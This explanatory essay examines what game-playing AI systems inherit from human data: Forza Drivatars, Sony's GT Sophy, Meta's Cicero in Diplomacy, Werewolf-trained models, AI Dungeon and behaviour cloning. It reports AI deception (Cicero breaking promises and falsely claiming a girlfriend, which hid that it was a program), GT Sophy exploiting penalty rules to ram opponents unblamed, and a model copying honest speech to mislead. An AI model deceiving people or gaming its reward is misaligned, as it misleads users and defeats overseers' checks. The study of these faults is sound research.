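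Players disagreed about whether the aggression switch worked. In another forum thread, *Limit aggression*, one player noticed no difference, and another thought that the switch toned the Drivatars down but that they still braked in front of people and rammed them from behind. In *Is there any word on the Drivatar aggression setting?*, several players were convinced that the switch worked backwards. One of them based this on more than 100 laps without an attack. Others had tried both settings for hours and could not tell them apart.

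One player in that thread argued that, with aggression limited, the cars kept to their line and barely reacted to other cars, so they drove into people in the middle of corners. He suggested parking across a hairpin bend and watching the cars pile up. If he was right, some of what players called aggression was a failure to react to other cars, which looks the same to the driver who gets hit.

Press tests did not settle much either. Engadget's *Forza Motorsport 5's 'Drivatar' system fine-tunes the competition* (2013) describes a two-hour session before the game's release, almost an hour of which went to creating a Drivatar. The hardest opponents blocked the writer well and the easiest were no challenge, so the difficulty settings had an effect, but he could not judge how closely any Drivatar resembled its owner.

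### Turn 10 stops copying players

Turn 10 stopped having its AI drivers, called Drivatars, learn from players in the 2023 *Forza Motorsport*. Creative director Chris Esaki said on a July 2023 livestream that the team had "ripped it all out", according to Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won't Learn How To Drive* (2023). He explained that the old system worked well only if most players drove cleanly. When people drove like hooligans and crashed into others, their driving carried over into other players' races.

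In the new game, a Drivatar copies a player's car designs and driver's suit but not their driving. Wccftech's *Forza Motorsport features machine learning powered AI* (2023) reported that the new AI drivers could choose from 19 racing lines for each combination of track, car and weather. They learned through reinforcement learning, according to TechRadar's *This AI improvement changes everything in Forza Motorsport*. In Turn 10's demonstration on the Maple Valley track, the new system was 13 seconds faster than the previous game's hardest opponent.

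Esaki was promoting a replacement, so he had a reason to criticise the old system. But Greenawalt and Giese had admitted to rude Drivatars years earlier, when they were promoting the copying of players. Developers with opposite incentives gave much the same account, so some of the aggression likely came from players, though how much is unclear. Wccftech also reported that the previous game, *Forza Motorsport 7*, had only three racing lines, which the developers had added by hand. So at least part of what players took for somebody's driving style in that game was Turn 10's work.

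The 2023 release also weakens the case against the players. Turn 10 had removed their driving, but complaints about aggression continued, so some of the aggression in the earlier games may have had nothing to do with players either. By January 2024, Top Gear reported, people were calling the new drivers erratic or overly aggressive, and Turn 10 had acknowledged complaints about abrupt braking. Turn 10 Studios' *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) describes continued work on how the cars behaved in traffic.

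It is harder to tell whether the latest notorious Drivatar learned its behavior from a player. When *Forza Horizon 6* came out in May 2026, a Drivatar named "bowie knife99" became known for ramming people, and players posted clips of themselves taking revenge (Windows Central, *Forza Horizon 6 players have it out for Bowie Knife99*). Gizchina's *Forza Horizon 6 Has a Villain* states that the game trains its Drivatars on real players, so a reckless player tends to get a reckless Drivatar. But an unsigned summary, Game Industry Library's *How Forza rebuilt their Drivatar AI system*, states that Drivatars use no human driving data and borrow only players' names and car designs. If that is correct, bowie knife99 did not learn to ram from the player it is named after. The reports may also be skewed, because players now look out for this Drivatar and sometimes hit it first.

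Playground Games said it was investigating complaints that its computer opponents were too fast, according to Pure Xbox's *Four 'Areas Of Improvement' Are Already Being Worked On* (2026). A patch in June adjusted the difficulty and fixed a problem with how Drivatars behaved at the start of a race. In *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage*, PC Gamer hoped this would mean fewer collisions at the start. A fault in the code for race starts would explain some of the complaints as well as a vengeful player would.

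### Bad manners without human data

Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, is a racing system that Sony AI built for the *Gran Turismo* series. It learned by reinforcement learning, not from human demonstrations. Its reward function, a formula that scores the results of each action, gave it points for progress along the track and deducted them for things such as collisions. Just over a week before its first public races against leading players in July 2021, it was ramming opponents out of the way and blocking them aggressively. Expert drivers at the game's developer, Polyphony Digital, told Sony that race officials would disqualify it.

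Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the team at first penalised GT Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it. The agent then drove timidly, braking when other cars came near and giving way to them. To demonstrate the effect, the team trained a version with very large penalties, and it pulled over, waited for all the other cars to pass and then drove round alone.

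The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that GT Sophy caused. Deciding who caused a collision is difficult because racing etiquette has no precise definition, and human officials judge each case from the replay. Sony had too few labelled collisions to train a network to assign blame, so the engineers wrote rules for it. Under every version of the rules, GT Sophy found ways to hit opponents without being blamed. These are exploits, like unfair shortcuts, and no player had demonstrated them.

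In the last week the engineers combined three penalties. A small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes because it did not depend on blame. A second, for running into the back of another car, grew with the square of the difference in speed, so hitting a car 20 km/h slower brought four times the penalty of hitting one 10 km/h slower. On one track, a third penalised collisions that were probably GT Sophy's fault, such as swerving into a car on a straight.

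In the July races, the GT Sophy cars received two collision penalties and a warning, and the human drivers received one penalty. These numbers are too small to show which side drove more cleanly. The humans won 86 points to 70. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) recounts that GT Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52. The system later became a permanent part of *Gran Turismo 7*.

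GT Sophy rammed and blocked without any human examples, so a Drivatar's ramming does not by itself show that it learned this from a person. Reinforcement learning still required human judgement, because the engineers had to turn the officials' idea of fair driving into penalties, and they consulted officials to do it. Turn 10 has since used players' collisions to train a penalty system instead of opponents. Turn 10 Studios' *In the Garage* explains that the system in the 2023 *Forza Motorsport* was trained to assign blame using collision data that came mostly from players.

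Sony also measured how GT Sophy's training opponents affected its manners. The team trained five new versions against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them all against the GT Sophy that had won in October. The versions trained only against the game's standard computer drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions, apparently because those drivers were too alike to prepare them for other opponents. Those trained against a mixture of standard drivers and well-behaved earlier versions of GT Sophy had the best scores and the fewest unsporting collisions.

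The third group of opponents consisted of earlier versions that tended to cause accidents. A behaviour clone trained on recordings of such reckless drivers would probably drive recklessly too. The versions that raced against these opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were not very competitive.

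## What do models learn from what players say to each other?

Players in a racing game can mistreat each other only through their driving, but in games with chat they can also threaten, flatter, lie and insult. A language model can learn from what players write by predicting what a person wrote next, much as Maia learns from moves. The flaws in the text depend partly on why people wrote it. Competitive players write to win, paid crowdworkers write what a researcher asks for, and volunteers write what they enjoy.

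### Tying Cicero's messages to its moves

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. Every turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their moves simultaneously. Players can rarely make much progress without an ally, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise.

Earlier programs had played a version of Diplomacy without messages. Meta's Cicero, which entered an online league in 2022, learned to negotiate from people's messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), used 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the site webDiplomacy. They took a language model already trained on internet text and trained it further to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the state of the board and the sender's rating on a five-point scale. Brown, Dinan and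 colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) explains that the team applied skill conditioning to the messages by always setting the rating to five during play, so that the model would write like roughly the top fifth of players.

Imitation alone would have produced plausible messages with little connection to Cicero's moves. So a separate planning program chose the moves, and the dialogue model wrote messages to fit them. To learn to do this, the model needed human messages paired with the plans behind them, but the recordings did not include the plans.

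Using the moves players then made as a substitute for their plans would have caused a problem when players lied. If England promised to support France and then attacked, for example, the model would learn that friendly words go with a hostile plan. To avoid this, the team trained a second network to predict the moves a conversation suggested, and left out the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. They found those turns by using a dialogue model to estimate how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn.

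The second network then labelled every training message with the moves the message suggested. The lies therefore stayed in the dialogue model's training data, but their labels matched what the liar had promised instead of what the liar did. On a small hand-labelled test set, the network scored 97% for matching the content of the messages, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

During play, the planning program supplied Cicero's actual plan for the current turn. Two expert players who co-wrote the paper judged messages written for 126 situations. They found that 93% of Cicero's messages fitted the plan, compared with 83% of those from a version that was given the board position but not the plan.

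### What the filters blocked

Cicero's dialogue model still made mistakes, so the team put its messages through several checks before sending them. These were the main ones:

| Check | What it blocked | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Messages that any of 16 classifiers rated as probably corrupted text | Rejected 53% of messages in tournament games |
| Mismatch with the plan | Messages that made Cicero's planned moves look less likely | Caught 65% of 20 known mismatches in a test |
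| Bad strategy | The worst three of eight candidate messages, when the choice clearly affected Cicero's expected score | Experts with a preference favoured the accepted message 62% of the time |
| Abuse | Messages with words or phrases on a blocklist | Caught 3 of about 1,300 unfiltered messages |

The strategy check affected honesty most. Cicero's messages followed its plan, so they sometimes revealed an upcoming attack to its target. The check tended to remove those messages, which helped keep targets unaware, though it did not require Cicero to send anything false.

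For the abuse check, the team could not use an ordinary toxicity detector, because a message such as "Let's attack France" is harmless in *Diplomacy*. They started from a public list of offensive words and added insults found in the players' messages. They also gave the model unfinished insults to see how it completed them. Brown and colleagues report that the human messages include many hateful and aggressive ones, and that the model rarely produced such messages in a peaceful conversation but was easy to provoke. This would be expected of a model that imitates people well, since people also insult each other mostly during quarrels. The count of three messages in 1,300 includes only those that the blocklist could recognise, and without the same count for human messages it doesn't show whether the model was politer than the players.

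### Did Cicero deceive people?

Cicero played 40 league games against 82 people who had not been told that one of their opponents was a program, and its average score was more than double theirs. Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, the team acknowledged that Cicero did not always do what it had discussed, because its plans could change, but denied that it lied intentionally to mislead opponents.

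Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game transcripts and disagreed. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so a program can deceive without having intentions. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan cannot explain this, because the promise to England came after the agreement with Germany.

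Cicero's design made such promises possible. Its messages were based on the planning program's moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the moves behind a message came from a network that imitated people, so a promise about next year might just be the kind of promise people make. Cicero also proposed whichever plausible move by its partner would help Cicero most, and it revised its plan after every message. We can't tell from the transcripts alone which of these led to the promise to England. A log of Cicero's plan at the time of each message would help.

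Park and colleagues also slightly overstate Meta's precautions when they write that Cicero was trained on a "truthful" subset of the data. Only the network that labelled the messages was trained on that subset.

Another of their examples has a simpler explanation. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where Cicero had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie that may have won the player's trust. But Brown and colleagues say Cicero tended to invent details about its personal life because players often chat about theirs. To reduce this, they blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet". A player who writes that he is on the phone with his girlfriend may well be telling the truth, but a program that copies the sentence says something false, even if nobody in the training data lied.

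*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Cicero deceived people, which a few striking transcripts cannot show. It used 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew they would face a program. They entered their intended moves before negotiating and marked which of their own messages were lies. Software then extracted the promised moves from the messages and compared them with the moves each player made. It counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient followed it and had not already planned to.

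| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises per message | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The result for persuasion is stronger. Cicero sent almost twice as many messages per seat as the human players did, which lowers its rate of broken promises per message. The software found about 1.3 broken promises per seat in a game for Cicero and 1.4 for people, which is a very small difference.

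The software was also unreliable. In a test, only 51% of the broken promises it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It looked back only as far as the previous message and could not detect a false offer of alliance, so it would probably have missed much of what Park and colleagues found. The two studies are compatible. Cicero sometimes misled people badly, but there is no good evidence that it did so more often than human players.

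People's impressions were even less reliable. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's messages of being lies. People marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the recipients spotted only five of them.

The human players marked 4.3% of their messages as lies. A model that copied them faithfully would be honest most of the time and lie occasionally, perhaps when it mattered most. Cicero also had a planner and filters, so we can't tell from its record how much deceit a model inherits from chat. A better test would be to run the dialogue model without the planner and filters and count its broken promises.

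Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but deceit probably contributed little to those wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero with different abilities to communicate. The most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), which was within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Talk may matter more against people, but Cicero clearly won mainly through its moves.

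### Lies that the rules allow

Wongkamjan and colleagues regard deception as necessary to mastering *Diplomacy*, so they treat Cicero's difficulty with it as a weakness, while Park and colleagues treat the deception they found as a danger. They disagree partly about what Cicero is for. Breaking a promise to England is a legitimate move because that player has agreed to a game in which promises can be broken, and a program that never broke one would be a poorer opponent. Breaking promises becomes a flaw if the same model later negotiates for people who expect it to keep its word.

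The lie about having a girlfriend is harder to excuse. The rules permit lies about alliances and moves, but the league players had not agreed to be misled about whether they were talking to a person. Meta disclosed only after the experiment that they had been playing with an AI.

A model can also learn deception without human liars to imitate. The poker program Pluribus learned by playing against itself, yet Park and colleagues note that it bluffed people into folding. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly attributes Cicero's deception to the incentives of the game. Revealing hostile plans puts a player at a disadvantage, so a system that writes messages in order to win will tend to conceal such plans. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's reward model to defend against deception by identifying proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

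In social-deduction games, some players have to lie. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and must pass as villagers while everyone debates whom to vote out. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) used 331 games from 17 expert players, with 3,759 speeches and 3,875 votes, to train a language model. Roles were random, so the same person might lie in one game and tell the truth in the next. This makes the lies easier to separate from honest talk than in *Diplomacy*, where anyone may betray anyone. A model given the speaker's role can learn to deceive mainly when playing a werewolf. Without the role, it would learn a mix of how werewolves and villagers speak.

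A model can also deceive by copying honest words. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained in Werewolf that learned, when playing villagers, to repeat what the Seer said. The Seer is a villager who can check other players' identities. In one game, the villagers repeated the Seer's speech word for word and voted out a werewolf. The researchers then tried the model in Chameleon, where one player doesn't know the secret word and has to hide that. In that role, the model repeated another player's clue and accusation, and the group voted out an innocent player. The model had copied these words from the current game, not from recordings of humans lying.

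### Bias and trolling

Players' chat also contains biases that have nothing to do with winning. Brown and colleagues searched the webDiplomacy messages for common pronouns and found that 75% were masculine and only 1% were feminine. Cicero overused masculine pronouns too, and could refer to a woman as "he". The lie filter didn't correct this bias because the people who wrote "he" were not lying.

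Meta's fantasy text game LIGHT shows that bias can also come from paid writers who aren't trying to win a game. Crowdworkers wrote its characters and conversations. *Queens are Powerful too* (2019) tested three remedies for gender bias in dialogue models, separately and together. The first was counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the training text with gendered words swapped, such as "queen" for "king". The second was collecting new text to counteract the bias. The third was bias control, which labels each training reply by whether it contains masculine words, feminine words, both or neither. The model receives this label as an input, just as Maia-2 receives a player's rating.

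The bias-control model's output closely matched its labels. With the label for masculine words only, 98% of the gendered words it produced were masculine, compared with 3% with the label for feminine words only and 46% with the label for both. Users could therefore choose the balance of masculine and feminine words, although the model could still produce biased text.

Meta later retrained LIGHT's model on conversations with the public. Volunteers are a cheap source of data, but some are trolls who will try to spoil it. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) tested how much trolls could harm a classifier that learns from people's labels to recognise unsafe messages. With only helpful contributors, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half the contributors were trolls who gave wrong labels, it rose to 31%. Removing all the trolls' data brought it down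 to 8%, which was still above 4% because the classifier had less data to learn from.

That 8% is a best case in which the system can identify every troll. Trolls who mislabeled only the unsafe messages, marking them as safe, still caused an error rate of 21%.

### What AI Dungeon took from amateur fiction

*AI Dungeon* is a text adventure in which a language model continues the story after whatever the player types. In December 2019 its creator, Nick Walton, released a much improved version built on OpenAI's GPT-2. According to the article *2019* from 50 Years of Text Games, he had trained the model further on interactive stories from the website ChooseYourStory. Some of the writers were upset to find their work in a public file.

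In *AuroraPurgatio* (2021), a pseudonymous critic called Aurora recovered this file after Walton had removed it. The file contained 93 hand-picked stories, with scenes of torture, sexual assault, racism and the murder of children. Aurora was angry with Walton's company, Latitude, and chose extracts to make a case against it, so they prove that the material was in the file but not how typical it was. Aurora accepted that the writers had every right to publish such fiction. Readers of a horror story have usually chosen it, but a model trained on one can put similar scenes into a story for a player who didn't want them.

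Characters' names are easier to trace than a violent scene, which could have come from almost anywhere on the web. Count Grey and Dr Kovas, two villains from the file, often turned up in players' adventures. Aurora found in May 2021 that they still appeared in similar roles in the GPT-3 version. Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), had confirmed that the company fine-tuned this version on text adventures too. This is good evidence that the model had learned particular stories and not just a general tendency toward dark fantasy.

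The origin of the sexual material is less clear. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some players complained of sexual themes they had not asked for. One had tried to mount a dragon to travel. Players also noticed that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. But many adults used it to write erotica on purpose, and OpenAI found that some players were prompting it to produce sexual stories about children.

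After a security flaw exposed players' stories, one player analysed 188,000 of them and found sexually explicit language in 31%. This figure does not measure what the model inherited, because the stories mix players' words with the model's, and players could delete the model's suggestions.

In April 2021, under pressure from OpenAI, Latitude introduced a filter for sexual content involving children. The filter was crude, and players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. An earlier, optional "safe mode" had blocked certain words, but WIRED reports that some players thought it improved the erotic writing, because the model switched to euphemisms.

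In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude admits that its fine-tuning data contained unsafe text. The company deleted that text and trained a new model, but the new model still produced unsafe stories. Latitude concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe text, which Latitude could not remove. Meanwhile, some players had lost their accounts over passages that the model had written.

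## Which faults come from the copying method and not from the players?

Many faults of game-playing clones have no source in the recordings, unlike two of *AI Dungeon*'s villains, which a critic traced to stories in its training file. A clone may keep falling off a track that its demonstrator drove safely, or get stuck against an obstacle that the demonstrator always jumped over. Because the players didn't make these mistakes, removing bad players from the data would not fix them.

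### Small slips that lead to bigger ones

A clone trains only on situations that its demonstrators reached, but once it plays, its own actions determine what comes next. In what researchers call compounding error, a mistake can take the clone somewhere no demonstrator went, where it has no example to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Suppose that, in the situations the demonstrator reaches, the clone picks a different action with probability ε. The task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Then

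J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 10. If each slip cost only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be at most εT, or 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks do reach the upper limit. If all the slips fall on the first step, an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps means a 10% chance of a wrong start. If a wrong start ruins all 100 steps, the expected number of ruined steps is 10. If the slips are spread evenly and none can be undone, the expected number is about 5.

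These calculations treat each action as either right or wrong. With continuous controls such as steering, every action is slightly off, and the errors can even grow exponentially, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026).

Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*. A person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and a simple linear model learned to steer from a tiny image of the screen. The clone kept falling off. Recording more laps did not help, because the person drove almost the same lap every time and rarely showed how to get back from the edge. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A clone that ended up right beside an obstacle had no example of how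 to get past it and often got stuck.

In their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the clone plays, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the program adds these labels to the data and retrains the clone. In the kart game, each round added one lap of data. The clone almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15.

With DAgger, the extra cost can fall to uεT. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the clone reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 2, the extra cost in the example above is at most 0.2. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. A good driver can steer a drifting kart back to the middle of the track, but if the clone loses its queen in chess, even a good player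 who takes over will probably lose.

DAgger also needs a demonstrator who is available to answer questions. Nobody can ask the players behind billions of Lichess games what they would have done in the positions a clone reaches. For Open-P2P, Yue and colleagues applied the idea only in the few sessions where a person took over from a stuck model.

Recordings of ordinary players may supply some of the recoveries that an expert's recordings lack, because weak players drift towards the edge or bump into walls and then have to get out again. Removing weak players from the data could therefore remove useful examples along with the mistakes.

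### Braking because the brake light is on

A clone can also predict its demonstrators' actions accurately by relying on the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a model that learns to drive from recordings of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. This works well on the recordings, but when the model is driving, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

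A model can learn to rely on the false cue of the previous action because actions usually last many frames. At 20 frames a second, a two-second stop fills 40 frames. A model that repeats the previous action gets 39 of them right and misses only the first, which matters most because that is when the player decides to stop.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in three Atari games by printing a small number on the screen to show the previous action. They trained identical networks on the same computer-generated demonstrations, with and without the number. In *Pong*, the network that saw the number predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored fewer points. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which a model given the car's recent path predicted better than one without it, but drove only about half as far on average (145 against 269)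 and needed more than twice as many interventions.

Causal confusion is therefore hard to notice, because the confused model scores better on the usual test, which is prediction on held-out recordings. For the same reason, chess models predict more accurately when they see earlier moves, but this gain may not carry over to playing whole games.

Recordings alone often cannot show whether the light causes the braking or the braking causes the light. Someone has to change the light and see what the driver does, or let the clone act. The 2019 paper's solution is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then find which inputs to hide by letting the network play or by asking an expert.

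A false cue can also appear in a single frame. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020) gives the example of the plasma gun in *Doom*, which leaves a long-lasting blue flash. The flash appears in most frames where the player is firing, so a model learns to fire when it sees one.

Yue and colleagues studied whether larger models and more data reduce this confusion. They began with a toy version of the braking problem. The network receives two yes-or-no inputs, whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake was on in the previous step, plus three inputs of random noise. In the training data, the driver brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. The measure of success is

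c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

The network is as likely to brake for the light as for the obstacle at c = 0, and ten times as likely to brake for the obstacle as for the light at c = 2.3. All the networks with at least one non-linear layer came to rely on the obstacle as they saw more data, and deeper ones did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule can solve the problem.

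Real games have no such list of true causes, so the team measured something narrower. The Open-P2P models receive both the video frames and the player's previous actions, and a lazy model could ignore the frames. The causality score tests for this by replacing about half the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, while leaving the actions alone:

score = Σ KL( f(o, a) ‖ f(õ, a) )

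Here f gives the model's action probabilities, o is the original frames, õ is the altered frames, and a is the past actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the score is high if altering the frames changes the model's action probabilities.

The team trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of about 500 million frames. The score generally rose with both model size and data, but this pattern didn't hold for the smallest dataset. This is good evidence that larger models with more data copy the previous action less blindly. It is weaker evidence about causal confusion in general, because a model that brakes for a dashboard light or fires at its own muzzle flash is using the frames and could get a high score. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better model.

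Leaving past actions out of the input would prevent this kind of copying. But the team found that models given past actions behaved more like people, holding a key down for a natural length of time before switching.

### What the player knew and the model cannot see

A video game keeps running while the player reacts. Suppose an enemy steps into a doorway and the player fires a fifth of a second later, when the enemy has already gone. The recording pairs the shot with a picture of an empty doorway and the pictures of the enemy with doing nothing. People also plan ahead and sometimes press a key before the event it is meant for.

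Kanervisto and colleagues measured the effect by retraining the clones with each action paired with an earlier picture. In one collection of Atari recordings, a shift of five frames (83 milliseconds) clearly raised the clones' scores in three of five games. In a second collection, where the game had waited for the player to act, the best shift was two frames (33 milliseconds) and the gains were smaller. Clones in two *Doom* scenarios improved slightly with a shift of 114 milliseconds. The researchers recommend a shift of about 100 milliseconds, though clones gained little or nothing in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Video Pinball*.

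Even with the shift, most of their clones were far worse than the players. In one *Doom* scenario, all three demonstrators got the highest possible score in every recorded game, so they had no weakness in their scores to pass on. Clones trained on each player separately still averaged between 4 and 11 points, while the human average was about 21. The researchers attribute the spread among the clones to differences in playing style, and some styles are evidently harder to copy than others.

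A larger clone that plays *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a team shooting game, shows both inherited habits and faults of its own. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, recorded 95 hours of play by joining public matches as spectators, and inferred the players' actions from changes in their position, ammunition and so on. They then trained the model further on about three hours of play by one strong player. Against human opponents, the model killed 0.59 enemies per death, close to a casual gamer's 0.64.

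The clone made several mistakes that people don't. It soon lost track of enemies who went behind cover, and it didn't use the direction of its teammates' fire to locate enemies. About once every ten minutes, it got permanently stuck. It also navigated badly in a part of the map that players rarely visit, as one would expect from compounding error.

Other faults came from gaps in the clone's input. It received no sound, so it could not react to footsteps and gunfire as players do. It also rarely reacted to the red marks that show a player where damage is coming from, because the spectator view does not display them.

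The loss function caused another fault during development. An early version predicted mouse movements as continuous numbers and learned by minimising squared error. When players went left about as often as right, the prediction with the smallest error was a point in between, so the clone headed between the two paths. Pearce and Zhu fixed this by making the model choose from a fixed list of movements, so it could give both directions a high probability and the middle a low one.

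A model trained to copy players may also fail to stick to a choice. A player who decides to go left keeps going left, but the recording doesn't include the decision. The *Counter-Strike* clone chose its actions 16 times a second, and drawing each movement at random according to its probability (sampling at temperature 1) made it jerky, so the developers had it take the most probable movement instead. Sampling this way can therefore make each choice as often as people do and still produce a sequence that no person would.

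In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) examined hidden plans under controlled conditions. They used a simulated robot arm and scripted demonstrations that mimic human ones, with varied plans, smooth movements and occasional mistakes. Because the script could produce unlimited demonstrations, they could rule out a shortage of data.

Models that chose one action at a time almost completely failed, while models that chose 25 actions at a time (action chunking) did far better. The researchers then changed the script to make a new plan at every step, so that no lasting plan was hidden from the model. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, so hidden plans seem to explain part of the failure, and compounding error may explain some of the rest.

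A model might be able to infer the plan from what has happened so far. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) studies problems where a learner can imitate an expert better as more observations reveal what the expert knew. But history also contains the demonstrator's previous actions, which are the false cue in causal confusion. When Park and Levine gave their models the recent history, the models fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse, even with unlimited data.

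The two problems overlap. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light. If the model's inputs don't include the hazard, the brake light may be the best available predictor of braking.

### Why 60 times more data did not help

The Open-P2P results suggest that these faults shrink as models and datasets grow. *KlaskTron-IL* found a limit to this in Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goals. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) first trained a clone on 27 minutes of human play on a robotic version of the board. The clone learned to follow the ball, but its peg drifted to the walls, which the human players avoided.

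To study the effect of more data, they replaced the people with a program trained by reinforcement learning. They recorded up to 5 million steps of its play and trained clones on increasing amounts:

| Steps of demonstration | Variation in the expert's actions that the clone predicted |
|---|---|
| 80,000 | 44% |
| 250,000 | 57% |
| 1 million | 62% |
| 5 million | 67% |

At every size, the clones did about 0.015 goals per episode worse than the expert, or one goal in 67 episodes of at most five seconds each. Sohm and colleagues blame compounding error, since better prediction in the expert's situations did not lead to better play in the situations the clones' own play led to.

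Yue and colleagues also found that prediction improves with data. For their largest model, the test loss followed

L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336

where D is the number of training frames. Each doubling of the data removes about 15% of the loss above the floor of 1.111. But they did not report how well models trained on different amounts of data played. They did compare model sizes in play, using the full dataset. The largest model finished a hovercraft course in 36.8 seconds on average, against 41.1 for the smallest, while scores in a simple shooting game barely changed.

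The two studies agree about prediction, but only the Klask study tested whether more data improves play. Their models were also very different. The Klask clones were networks with two layers of 64 units that received one moment at a time as input, whereas the Open-P2P models have at least 150 million parameters and receive the last ten seconds. The Klask study also blanked out the velocities in the clones' input, because velocities in the human recordings would have revealed the action the clones had to predict. This left the clones without direct information about which way the ball was moving, so missing context may explain part of the plateau. Nobody has repeated the test with a larger network, and the gap in goals is so small that a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

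### How to test whether a fault is inherited

To tell whether a clone got a fault from its demonstrators, a researcher can check how often and in which situations the fault occurs in the recordings. The clone should sample at temperature 1, because other temperatures would distort its error rates.

The check works best in two stages. First, the researcher gives the clone situations from recordings it was not trained on and compares its choices with the players'. The clone cannot drift here, because the recording supplies each new situation. Then the researcher lets the clone play freely and counts the same fault again.

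| In recorded situations | In free play | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| As often as the players, in the same situations | As often as the players | The players |
| As often as the players, in the same situations | More often | Compounding error or causal confusion |
| As often overall, but at different moments | Varies | Missing context |
| More often than the players | More often | Wrong action labels or a poorly fitted model |

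A clone can do something as often as players do without doing it in the same situations, so the overall rate alone can mislead. Suppose players fire at an empty doorway in 2% of the frames that show one, always after hearing footsteps. A clone without sound could also fire in 2% of those frames, but at random. To separate compounding error from causal confusion, researchers can alter the suspected cue, such as by switching off the brake light in the picture. If the clone stops braking while the obstacle is still there, it has learned the wrong cause.

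Chess models are the easiest to test because the model sees the same board as the player, and the position doesn't change while the model chooses a move. But the accuracy results for Maia and its successors cover only positions people reached, so they don't measure how often the models blunder in their own games.

Researchers have done only parts of the test for real-time games. The Klask clone spent time at the walls, which the players avoided, so this behavior fails the first check. Pearce and Zhu compared where the *Counter-Strike* clone and the strong player spent their time on the map. On a measure of difference from the player, where 0 means identical, the clone scored 0.35 and the game's built-in bots scored 0.64, so the clone had largely picked up the player's routes.

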